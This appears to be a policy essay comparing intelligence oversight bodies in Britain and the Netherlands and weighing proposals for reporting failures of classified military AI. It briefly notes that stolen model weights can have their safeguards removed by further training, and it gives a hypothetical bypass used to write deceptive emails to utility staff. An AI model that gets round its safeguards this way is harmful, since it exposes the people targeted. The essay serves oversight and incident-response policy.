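Leveson has the legal power to demand documents, and he has had to use it. In July 2024 the Foreign Secretary refused to let him see some assessments that officials had cited in applications for operations abroad, the first such refusal by any authority. Leveson made a formal demand to the next Foreign Secretary and got the documents in September.

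A false answer is harder to deal with than a refusal, because the overseer may not know that anything is missing. MI5 told courts that it had never departed from its policy of neither confirming nor denying that a man known as Agent X was its informant, but one of its officers had told a BBC journalist that he was. MI5 twice gave IPCO the same assurance, which was exposed as false only because the journalist had kept evidence of the conversations.

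Leveson's deputy, Sir John Goldring, found serious and systemic failures, according to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026). The officer had known the truth throughout, others at MI5 had also known it, and the agent's file contained evidence that should have prompted questions. In 2022, IPCO's inspectors had found significant failings in how MI5 handled the agent and had made it change its procedures. But the commissioner relied on MI5's word about what the officer had told the BBC. Leveson, who had praised the agencies' "healthy culture of self-reporting" a year earlier, said that such failures "undermine the entire basis of oversight".

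The public also hears about errors late. Leveson sent his report on 2024 to the prime minister in July 2025, and Parliament received it in December. According to IPCO's *Annual Reports*, the report on 2023 came out in May 2025, nearly 17 months after that year ended. The prime minister, after consulting IPCO, can leave out material that would harm national security. Money is another constraint. IPCO's budget fell by about 4% for 2025/26, to £15.31 million, although applications for communications data had risen by 31.5% since 2020.

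### The Dutch approval committee

The Netherlands assigns approval and review to separate bodies. One committee, the TIB, approves or blocks the most intrusive operations of the country's civilian intelligence service (AIVD) and military intelligence service (MIVD). Another, the CTIVD, reviews what the services do during and after those operations.

The TIB has three members, two with long experience as judges and one technical expert. It had 17 staff at the end of 2025 and a budget of €2.15 million. When one of the services wants to hack a computer or tap a phone, the responsible minister must first give permission. The TIB then checks that the operation is necessary and as narrowly targeted as possible, that the harm is in proportion to the goal, that no milder method would work, and that the paperwork is complete. If the TIB finds the minister's permission unlawful, the service may not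 go ahead. In urgent cases the service can start on the minister's spoken approval, but it must destroy what it collected if the TIB later rules against the operation.

In 2025 the TIB reviewed 4,615 requests and ruled 206 unlawful, or 4.5%, up from 3.6% the year before. More than a quarter of the rulings against the AIVD were for avoidable sloppiness, such as missing information, which the committee linked partly to the service's decision to do less internal legal checking. The services corrected and resubmitted nearly 70% of the rejected requests, and the TIB then approved them. It never approved the other 60, about one a week. Many of those involved people or companies that were not under suspicion but might lead to someone who was.

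The TIB also considers technical risk. It blocked one MIVD hacking request because the service had not described the operation's specific risks, which the committee happened to know about. It reasoned that without this information neither the minister nor the committee could judge whether the operation was proportionate. Stuxnet is a good example of why someone outside the program should ask whether an operation is proportionate before it starts.

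Since July 2024, a temporary law has let ministers appeal some of the TIB's rulings to the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court. The defense minister brought the first appeal and won because the TIB had misunderstood the scope of the operation. Appeals make the TIB more accountable, but it now has to write much longer rulings and takes longer to make some decisions.

In one case, the TIB advised a service on how to get the TIB's approval, which suggests how close a small committee can get to the services it checks. The committee realized that it would have to reject a renewal under the temporary law, which would interrupt an operation that had been running for years. It called the service and suggested applying under the ordinary law instead. The service did, and the committee approved the request immediately. The committee thought stopping the operation would have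 been bad for national security, and it may have been right. It also openly described the episode in its annual report.

### The Dutch review committee

The CTIVD's inspectors can log into the services' systems, so they depend less on what the services choose to report. They can enter any workplace, and employees must answer their questions, under oath if necessary. The committee chooses its own investigations, tells Parliament when it starts one and publishes the results except for state secrets, according to its annual report, *Jaarverslag 2025*. Ministers can respond to a draft before publication. The committee also handles complaints and reports of wrongdoing from the services' staff, and at least twice a year it reviews a sample of the services' decisions on whether to report unknown software flaws.

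In November 2025 the CTIVD published two reports on how the intelligence services had protected state secrets, after two people who worked for the national counterterrorism coordinator were arrested on suspicion of leaking them. It found that the AIVD had broken the law in three ways. The service had passed on personal data by word of mouth when the law didn't allow it, had taken four years to record this, and had not routinely checked that a certificate required for access to internationally classified information was properly issued and renewed. The NSA has never had a public inquiry like this, covering its own mistakes, over EternalBlue. The CTIVD doesn't publish all its reports, and another that year, on how the AIVD had treated a man named Nissi, went only to a committee of Parliament.

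Most of the CTIVD's findings aren't binding. In December 2023 it told the heads of the services that some of their cybersecurity work with private companies was unlawful because it had no adequate legal basis. The ministers disagreed, and in February 2025 the committee took the dispute to Parliament. The services promised written rules for early 2026 but did not accept that they had broken the law. The temporary law gives the committee binding powers over a few activities, such as how long the services may keep large datasets and, since October 2025, some parts of hacking operations.

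The committee has so far published little about AI. In September 2025 it announced a preliminary study of how both services use AI and automated data analysis, and of the risks to citizens. It would then decide whether to examine if that use was legal. From October 2025 the committee was ready to enforce the temporary law, except for the part on automated analysis of data from bulk interception.

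The CTIVD's findings on the data that such tools would use are not encouraging. In 2026 it examined how the services filter the large streams of communications they intercept. Its report, *Filteren uit een ongerichte stroom gegevens*, says the services used terms inconsistently and lacked some of the checks that would help the filters work properly. It was also unclear whether they stored only metadata where the rules allowed nothing more. After another inquiry, into large datasets, the AIVD and MIVD acknowledged that many of the problems were in technical management and in control over who had access to which data. An investigator reconstructing an AI error would need records of how the data was managed and who had access to it.

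### How the designs compare

| Body | Independence | Access | Power to stop an activity | Duty to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US air-crash boards | Officers chosen by military commanders | Wreckage, data and witnesses; only the safety board gets confidential statements | None, though commanders can ground aircraft | Accident report, without classified parts; safety report stays confidential |
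| US nuclear safety board | Civilian experts from outside the department | Almost everything, by law since 2019 | None | Recommendations, without classified parts |
| UK commissioner | Senior judges | Any relevant document, on demand | Judges can refuse many kinds of warrant | Yearly report, which the prime minister can cut |
| Dutch TIB | Two former judges and a technical expert | What the services submit, plus answers to questions | Can block any request it reviews | Yearly report, with a secret annex for Parliament |
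| Dutch CTIVD | Committee that sets its own agenda | Direct access to the services' systems | Only for some activities under the temporary law | Reports, except for state secrets |

The British judges and the TIB have the most power to stop an operation, but they use it when they know least about how the operation will turn out. They can ask whether a hacking tool or an AI model seems safe, but they must rely on what the agency tells them. The CTIVD can examine what happened, but usually too late to prevent the harm. That seems a good reason to have both kinds of oversight. The two Dutch committees want to combine them in a single body, partly because their work increasingly overlaps. The government has agreed in principle, and the new law is due in 2028.

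The refusal rate is 4.5% in the Netherlands and 0.2% in Britain. The Dutch may be stricter, but part of the gap comes from how each country handles incomplete requests. The TIB counts a request with missing paperwork as unlawful, while British judges often ask for more information before they decide. The share of requests that the TIB never approved, 1.3%, is fairer to compare with the British rate. The countries also differ in how often agencies act before getting approval. In Britain about 14% of warrants for targeted interception and hacking were urgent in 2024, while the Dutch services used their urgent procedure for 2.9% of requests in 2025.

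Capture, in which overseers come to share the outlook of the people they oversee, is probably the greatest risk for the air-crash boards, because their members return to ordinary military careers. Judges and outside experts have less to fear from the agencies, but they still depend on the government for staff, money and appointments. The nuclear board has had more trouble from neglect than from capture.

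Self-reporting is the hardest of these weaknesses to fix. No overseer can read everything, and an agency that conscientiously reports typing errors may still hide errors that would embarrass it. Direct access to the agency's systems, like the CTIVD's, helps only if inspectors know where to look and the agency kept the records. The air-crash boards give the person who made the mistake a reason to admit it. That might not have worked on the MI5 officer in the Agent X case, who had broken a rule and had an account of events to defend, but it could work on an analyst who trusted a wrong label.

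Each of these bodies is also limited to its own remit. The Dutch and British ones supervise intelligence services, and neither the air-crash boards nor the nuclear board is responsible for finding out why a weapon that worked properly hit a school. The TIB notes that intelligence services increasingly run operations together while their overseers hardly cooperate, and a group of overseers from several countries has identified a gap in the supervision of joint activities. If two allies shared a targeting model and it failed, each overseer might see only its own country's records.

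## Proposals for handling incidents in classified AI

Existing oversight bodies developed in response to plane crashes, nuclear sites and wiretaps. Lawyers, researchers and members of Congress have since proposed rules specifically for AI, and several borrow from the rules for covert action, hacks and software flaws. AI fails in some of the same ways as other software, but the differences affect which of these rules would work.

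### What carries over from cyber incidents

In both fields, an agency may learn of a danger before the people exposed to it do, and the same product often runs in secret and in public. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their most advanced AI on its classified networks (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). If an analyst finds a fault in one of these models, a hospital's version may have it too. The agency must then decide whether to tell the maker, as the NSA had to with EternalBlue. It is unclear whether the VEP, which Healey and Daniel already want to change, covers a weakness in a trained model.

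A bigger difference is what defenders can do after a theft. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. Nobody can recall a stolen exploit or stolen weights, but a patch protects every computer that installs it from the exploit, and there is no equivalent for weights. The thief can remove the model's safeguards with some more training, and the company can't cut off access or force an update. Defenders can only prepare for what the model can do and wait for it to become outdated. If an agency has trained the model on classified documents, the weights may also contain fragments of them, because models sometimes memorize text.

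A rival can also copy much of a model's ability without breaking in, by asking it a huge number of questions and training a new model on the answers. The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, is aimed at foreign adversaries who extract the key features of American models. Models on classified networks are fairly safe from this method because outsiders can't query them, but many of the same models have public versions.

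Ordinary errors are also harder to reproduce than exploits. An exploit usually works on a given version of a program or it doesn't, while a language model may answer the same question correctly most of the time. Suppose a model wrongly merges two people's records one time in 200. If each attempt is independent, a tester who repeats the question 100 times has a 61% chance (0.995^100) of never seeing the mistake, and would need about 600 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An agency that screens 2,000 names with the model would make about ten such mistakes.

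Models also change quickly. The House Armed Services Committee's May 2026 draft of *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* sets a goal of putting new AI systems on Pentagon-wide platforms within 30 days of their public release. Investigators who take longer than that may be studying a model that nobody uses anymore. The draft also calls for a registry of each system's version history and performance, which would help investigators if the Pentagon also kept the old versions. Correcting a model requires more testing than a typical software patch, because retraining can change its answers to unrelated questions. The vendor could do some of that testing, but it usually can't see the incident that prompted the correction.

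### Learning that a system exists

Overseers can't ask about the failure of a system they don't know exists. In *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security*, published in Just Security during the Biden administration, Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center and Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union proposed that Congress either expand the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board or create a new authority to cover all AI in national security systems. Each agency would appoint a senior official to tell the authority about every such system, existing or proposed.

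The authority could examine training data, tests and models, and could obtain subpoenas for vendors through the attorney general. It would follow a system from the decision to deploy it through later changes. It would have to seek declassification of its reports. It could recommend that an agency stop using a system but couldn't order it to.

This plan handles access better than incidents, because it doesn't require an agency to tell the authority when a system fails. The board it is modeled on also hasn't worked properly since it lost its quorum in January 2025. Brookings' *Why dismantling the PCLOB and CSRB threatens privacy and national security* (2025) warned that weakening this board and the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major hacks, would deprive Congress of information it needs for oversight. A new authority would be just as vulnerable unless Congress let its members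 stay in office until their successors arrived.

A common objection is that overseers lack the skill to judge AI. This objection fit the privacy board, which had 25 staff at the end of 2023, only one of them identified as a technologist. Patel and Toomey propose appointing members with expertise in machine learning, making all members full-time, paying technical staff more and adding a committee of outside experts. The Pentagon should also have more of its own people to consult, since last year's defense act required a team to assess AI models by June 2026 and a department-wide framework by June 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. But many of the best questions after an accident aren't very technical, such as whether anyone retested the model after its last update, who checked its output and whether the logs still exist.

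In *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?*, Deeks (2023) outlines a statute that would rely more on the president and Congress. It would require the president to sign an "AI Determination" before an agency used a high-risk tool. The document would describe the tool, name the agencies allowed to use it, and conclude that its use was necessary, lawful and worth the risk.

Deeks's proposed statute would cover AI tools that pose a significant risk of death, or whose exposure could seriously damage American diplomatic or military relations. Her examples include AI that starts using force on its own and AI that leads directly to decisions to detain people. The president would notify certain congressional committees soon after signing off on such a tool and keep them "fully and currently informed", including about significant failures. In a later article for Just Security, Deeks also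 suggested a joint congressional committee on AI with a permanent staff.

The obvious objection to imposing these duties on agencies is that they would slow operations down. Requiring a signature would probably add only a modest delay, because the president would sign once for each tool, not each time someone used it. Deeks would also accept signatures from Cabinet officials. The objection is stronger against a proposal from LawAI, a legal research institute, under which Congress would ban certain types of AI in "Protected Use Cases" until it approved a detailed plan from the president. This would give Congress real control, but a divided Senate could delay a useful system for months.

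Patel raises a harder problem for Deeks's statute. Laws on covert action and war powers are written for separate events that someone can report, while an AI system that supports battlefield commanders may run continuously. Congress would have to define which of the system's decisions or errors require notice. If the statute just used the phrase "significant failures", the agency would largely decide for itself what to report, as it does now with intelligence failures.

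### Reporting a failure

One way to define an incident is to compare what happened with what the developer promised. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a three-phase regime based on this definition for companies that release frontier models to the public.

In the preparatory phase, a company writes a structured argument, backed by test results, that its model doesn't pose an unacceptable threat. Any event that weakens a claim in this "national security case" then counts as an incident. If the company claimed that nobody could bypass the model's safeguards, and someone bypassed them to write deceptive emails to power company employees, the company would have to report the bypass even if the emails didn't cause an outage.

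The rapid response phase starts when the company discovers the incident. The company has 24 hours to notify a government agency, which coordinates any emergency response, such as warning the power companies. In the last phase, the agency investigates the cause using the company's logs and access to the model. It can then order that company, and others with the same weakness, to improve their safeguards. Ortega based the 24-hour deadline on rules for nuclear plants, aviation and biological research. Nuclear plants, for example, have between one and 24 hours to report, depending on how serious the event is.

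A company that promises little will have few incidents to report. Ortega acknowledges this and suggests letting the agency review each case to make sure it contains broad claims. A larger limitation is that the regime binds only companies, and only for models they have released to the public. An agency that uses AI could still borrow the definition. Before using a tool, it would write down what it expected the tool to do, such as telling apart people with similar names. A wrong match would then clearly count as an incident, unlike under the White House's definition.

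Section 1501 of the House draft would require the Pentagon to create a program to report, track and fix AI incidents, including unintended harm, near misses and operation outside approved limits. For one class of incidents, presumably the most serious, the Pentagon would have to confirm that any fixes were in place before it kept using the system. The draft would protect service members, civilian employees and contractors who report problems in good faith from retaliation "on the basis of that report alone".

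Wiley Rein, in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), says no federal program comprehensively monitors AI incidents. It also warns that contractors may become less willing to share unfinished models with the government. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). It is unclear whether either version still includes section 1501.

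Banning a faulty AI tool until it is fixed could lead to deaths in a war. A commander might reasonably prefer a tool that is wrong one time in 200 to having no tool. A sensible compromise would let the commander keep using it for a short time if a person judged every case before seeing the tool's answer.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* would set reporting deadlines for both companies and the Pentagon. Contractors that supply frontier models would have 72 hours to report stolen weights or tampering, and seven days to report serious vulnerabilities or worrying model behavior. The Pentagon would have to notify the armed services committees within seven days of receiving a report or discovering an incident itself. For high-consequence uses, such as support for lethal targeting, the bill would also require a senior official's approval, detailed logs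 and a named person or chain of people accountable for decisions.

In October, Gillibrand and Senator Jim Banks introduced a narrower bill for contractors with AI deals worth $100 million or more. According to Vincent, it has similar deadlines and would require these companies to certify every 90 days that the information they have given the Pentagon is still accurate. Only companies would have to report under the bill.

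Gillibrand's earlier bill mostly defines incidents as security breaches and dangerous model behavior. If a model mistook a school for a barracks, the error might not count as an incident unless the defense secretary decided it should. The bill also relies on contractors to discover problems they usually can't see.

Each additional recipient increases the risk that a report will leak. The earlier bill would send each contractor's report to at least six offices. A central database of weaknesses in military AI would be almost as valuable to a spy as a collection of exploits. But the first notice needs only a code name, a brief description of the failure and the number of people harmed. The technical records could stay at the agency, where cleared overseers could read them.

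Defenders of secrecy may also object that adversaries have no such duties to report, though China does have a rule on reporting software flaws. A classified notice to American overseers doesn't help China unless it leaks, and it may help the US military find its own mistakes sooner. The objection is stronger against publication.

### Publishing the numbers

Just Security's *Bringing Transparency to National Security Uses of Artificial Intelligence* proposes that every agency publish an annual report on its national security AI, including error rates and the decisions the systems informed. For systems that affect the rights or safety of people in the United States, the report would also include how many people were affected and how. If redacting secrets would make a document unreadable, the agency would write an unclassified summary. The House draft would similarly require the Pentagon to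 give Congress an unclassified count of AI incidents every year from 2027 through 2031, with a classified annex if necessary.

The proposed figures follow the example of the government's annual surveillance statistics. Patel notes that one warrantless program, run under Section 702 of the surveillance law, targeted nearly 300,000 people in 2024. Publishing that number didn't reveal who they were. (Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026, after Congress deadlocked over renewing it, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).)

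AI error rates can reveal weaknesses to an enemy. If the Pentagon published that a targeting model often failed in snow, an enemy would know when to move its tanks. The Pentagon could more safely publish totals and broad causes, such as bad data or a faulty update, without the conditions that triggered the errors. When there are very few incidents, it could give a range, as technology companies do for secret surveillance orders. A low total may only mean that people aren't reporting mistakes.

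### A wrong match on a classified network

Suppose a US military command uses a commercial language model on a classified network to match travelers' names against a list of suspected arms smugglers. After an update, the model begins merging the records of people with similar names about one time in 200. The command screens 2,000 travelers and passes the matches to a friendly government, whose police detain about ten innocent people along with some real smugglers. An analyst then notices that one detainee was in a hospital on the day his file places him at a port. The analyst enters the name again and gets the right answer.

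One day after this discovery, the police holding the ten detainees most need to know about it. A responsible commander would call them, but public US rules on AI set no deadline for that call. The analyst's superiors probably know, but the vendor doesn't. Ortega's 24-hour deadline wouldn't apply as written, because the vendor hasn't discovered anything. If the deadline also bound the command, a second agency would know by now and could call the police itself. There is no need to publish anything yet, and a private request to check certain names again would reveal very little about the tool.

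By the third day, other commands may be using the same version of the model. The public rules on AI set no deadline for warning them or the vendor. The House program would give the analyst a protected way to report the error and put a Pentagon official in charge of tracking it. Deeks's statute would probably cover the tool, because it leads directly to detentions. The president would then have to tell the committees about a significant failure, but the requirement to keep them "fully and currently informed" sets no deadline. The 72-hour limit in Gillibrand's bill wouldn't apply, because nobody stole the weights or tampered with the model.

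The Pentagon could now tell the vendor that this version sometimes treats people with similar names as the same person, without saying whose names it was checking. The vendor could then warn hospitals that use the model to match patient records. If the arrests were already in the news, the Pentagon could say publicly that it had given a partner incorrect information about some of the people and was correcting it.

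Under the present rules, Congress might know about the error after thirty days if the Pentagon had decided it was a significant intelligence failure. Otherwise, a complaint from the analyst to an inspector general could have reached the intelligence committees if it qualified as an urgent concern. Gillibrand's bill would have required notice to the armed services committees by then, but only if the error was an incident the bill covers. An oversight authority like the one Patel and Toomey propose would have known that the tool existed, and could demand the logs and the saved model once it heard about the error.

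By this point the government could announce that a software error had led a partner to wrongly detain ten people, that those people were now free, and whom they should contact. This would confirm that the United States shares names with at least one other government, but arms smugglers surely assume that already.

A year later, there may still be no public disclosure under the present rules. The policy that the White House ordered in June 2026 is supposed to include reporting requirements, but officials may not have issued it. Under the House program, Congress would have an unclassified count that included this error, and an oversight authority might have published its own review. A useful public entry could be short and name no model, partner or suspect. For example, it could read, "An identity-matching tool contributed to ten wrongful detentions abroad. Nobody had retested it after an update.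 We now test every update."

None of these proposals would give the ten people a right to compensation, and the rule against claims for harm in foreign countries would probably block a lawsuit. Patel and Toomey concede that an oversight board is no substitute for notifying the people affected and giving them a remedy. A duty to tell victims, like the one Britain's commissioner has, would at least let them ask for a payment.

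### Three past failures as a test

The table applies the proposals to EternalBlue, Stuxnet and the Minab strike. Most of the proposals cover only AI, so the EternalBlue and Stuxnet columns assume that Congress had extended them to secret hacking tools. The row on 24-hour reports also assumes that the reporting requirement applied to agencies. The Stuxnet entries assume that reports of an American role are correct.

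| Proposal | Binds | EternalBlue | Stuxnet | Minab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight authority | Agencies, and vendors through subpoenas | An outside inquiry into the theft, but no earlier warning | Probably no change, because the existing board can't examine covert operations | An inquiry outside the command's control, but probably no correction of the outdated target entry |
| Signed approval and notice to Congress | Agencies | Little change, because Congress was already owed notice of major intelligence failures | Little change, because covert actions already need a signed finding | Committees told about the targeting tools before the war, but no public findings |
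| 24-hour reports | Companies only, as written | Possibly a fix months earlier, but hospitals could still have been slow to install it | DHS told what the worm did, but no change in its spread | Lessons shared sooner with other commanders, but the strike still happens |
| House incident program | The Pentagon | An internal record and correction, but no public warning | Unclear, because nobody has officially said which agency was involved | A protected way to report stale data, and perhaps a fix before further use |
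| Gillibrand's bill | Companies and the Pentagon | Armed services committees told of the theft within a week, but not the public | Little change, because the worm apparently escaped through a mistake and not a theft | Logs and a named decision-maker, but perhaps no incident report |
| Published statistics | Agencies | A yearly count, too late to help | Probably no change while the government denies or ignores its role | A yearly count, but no explanation of the strike |

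The 24-hour rule would probably have made the most difference in the EternalBlue case. Microsoft's fix came seven months after the Shadow Brokers released their first sample, and a second agency with authority over the response could have pressed for an earlier warning. The NSA might still have replied that it didn't yet know exactly what the thieves had, so the rule would need to cover suspected thefts. Gillibrand's bill does this for model weights by including credible evidence of attempts to steal them.

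Nearly every proposal would fail to cover a case like Stuxnet if it exempted covert action. Congress could instead require that, once a covert program reaches American computers, whoever runs the operation tell a few cleared people at the Department of Homeland Security what the program does. Those officials could then advise factories to check their controllers without saying, or even knowing, who wrote the program.

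The Minab strike shows a problem with any reporting rule that applies only after an "AI incident". It is still unclear whether a model assessed the school, so the Pentagon could have argued that no such incident had occurred. Part of an investigation's purpose is to find out whether AI contributed. A better rule would require a report whenever a strike kills civilians and the military used AI anywhere in choosing the targets. Commanders would then have to save the model and its inputs that day, before anyone knew whether they mattered.
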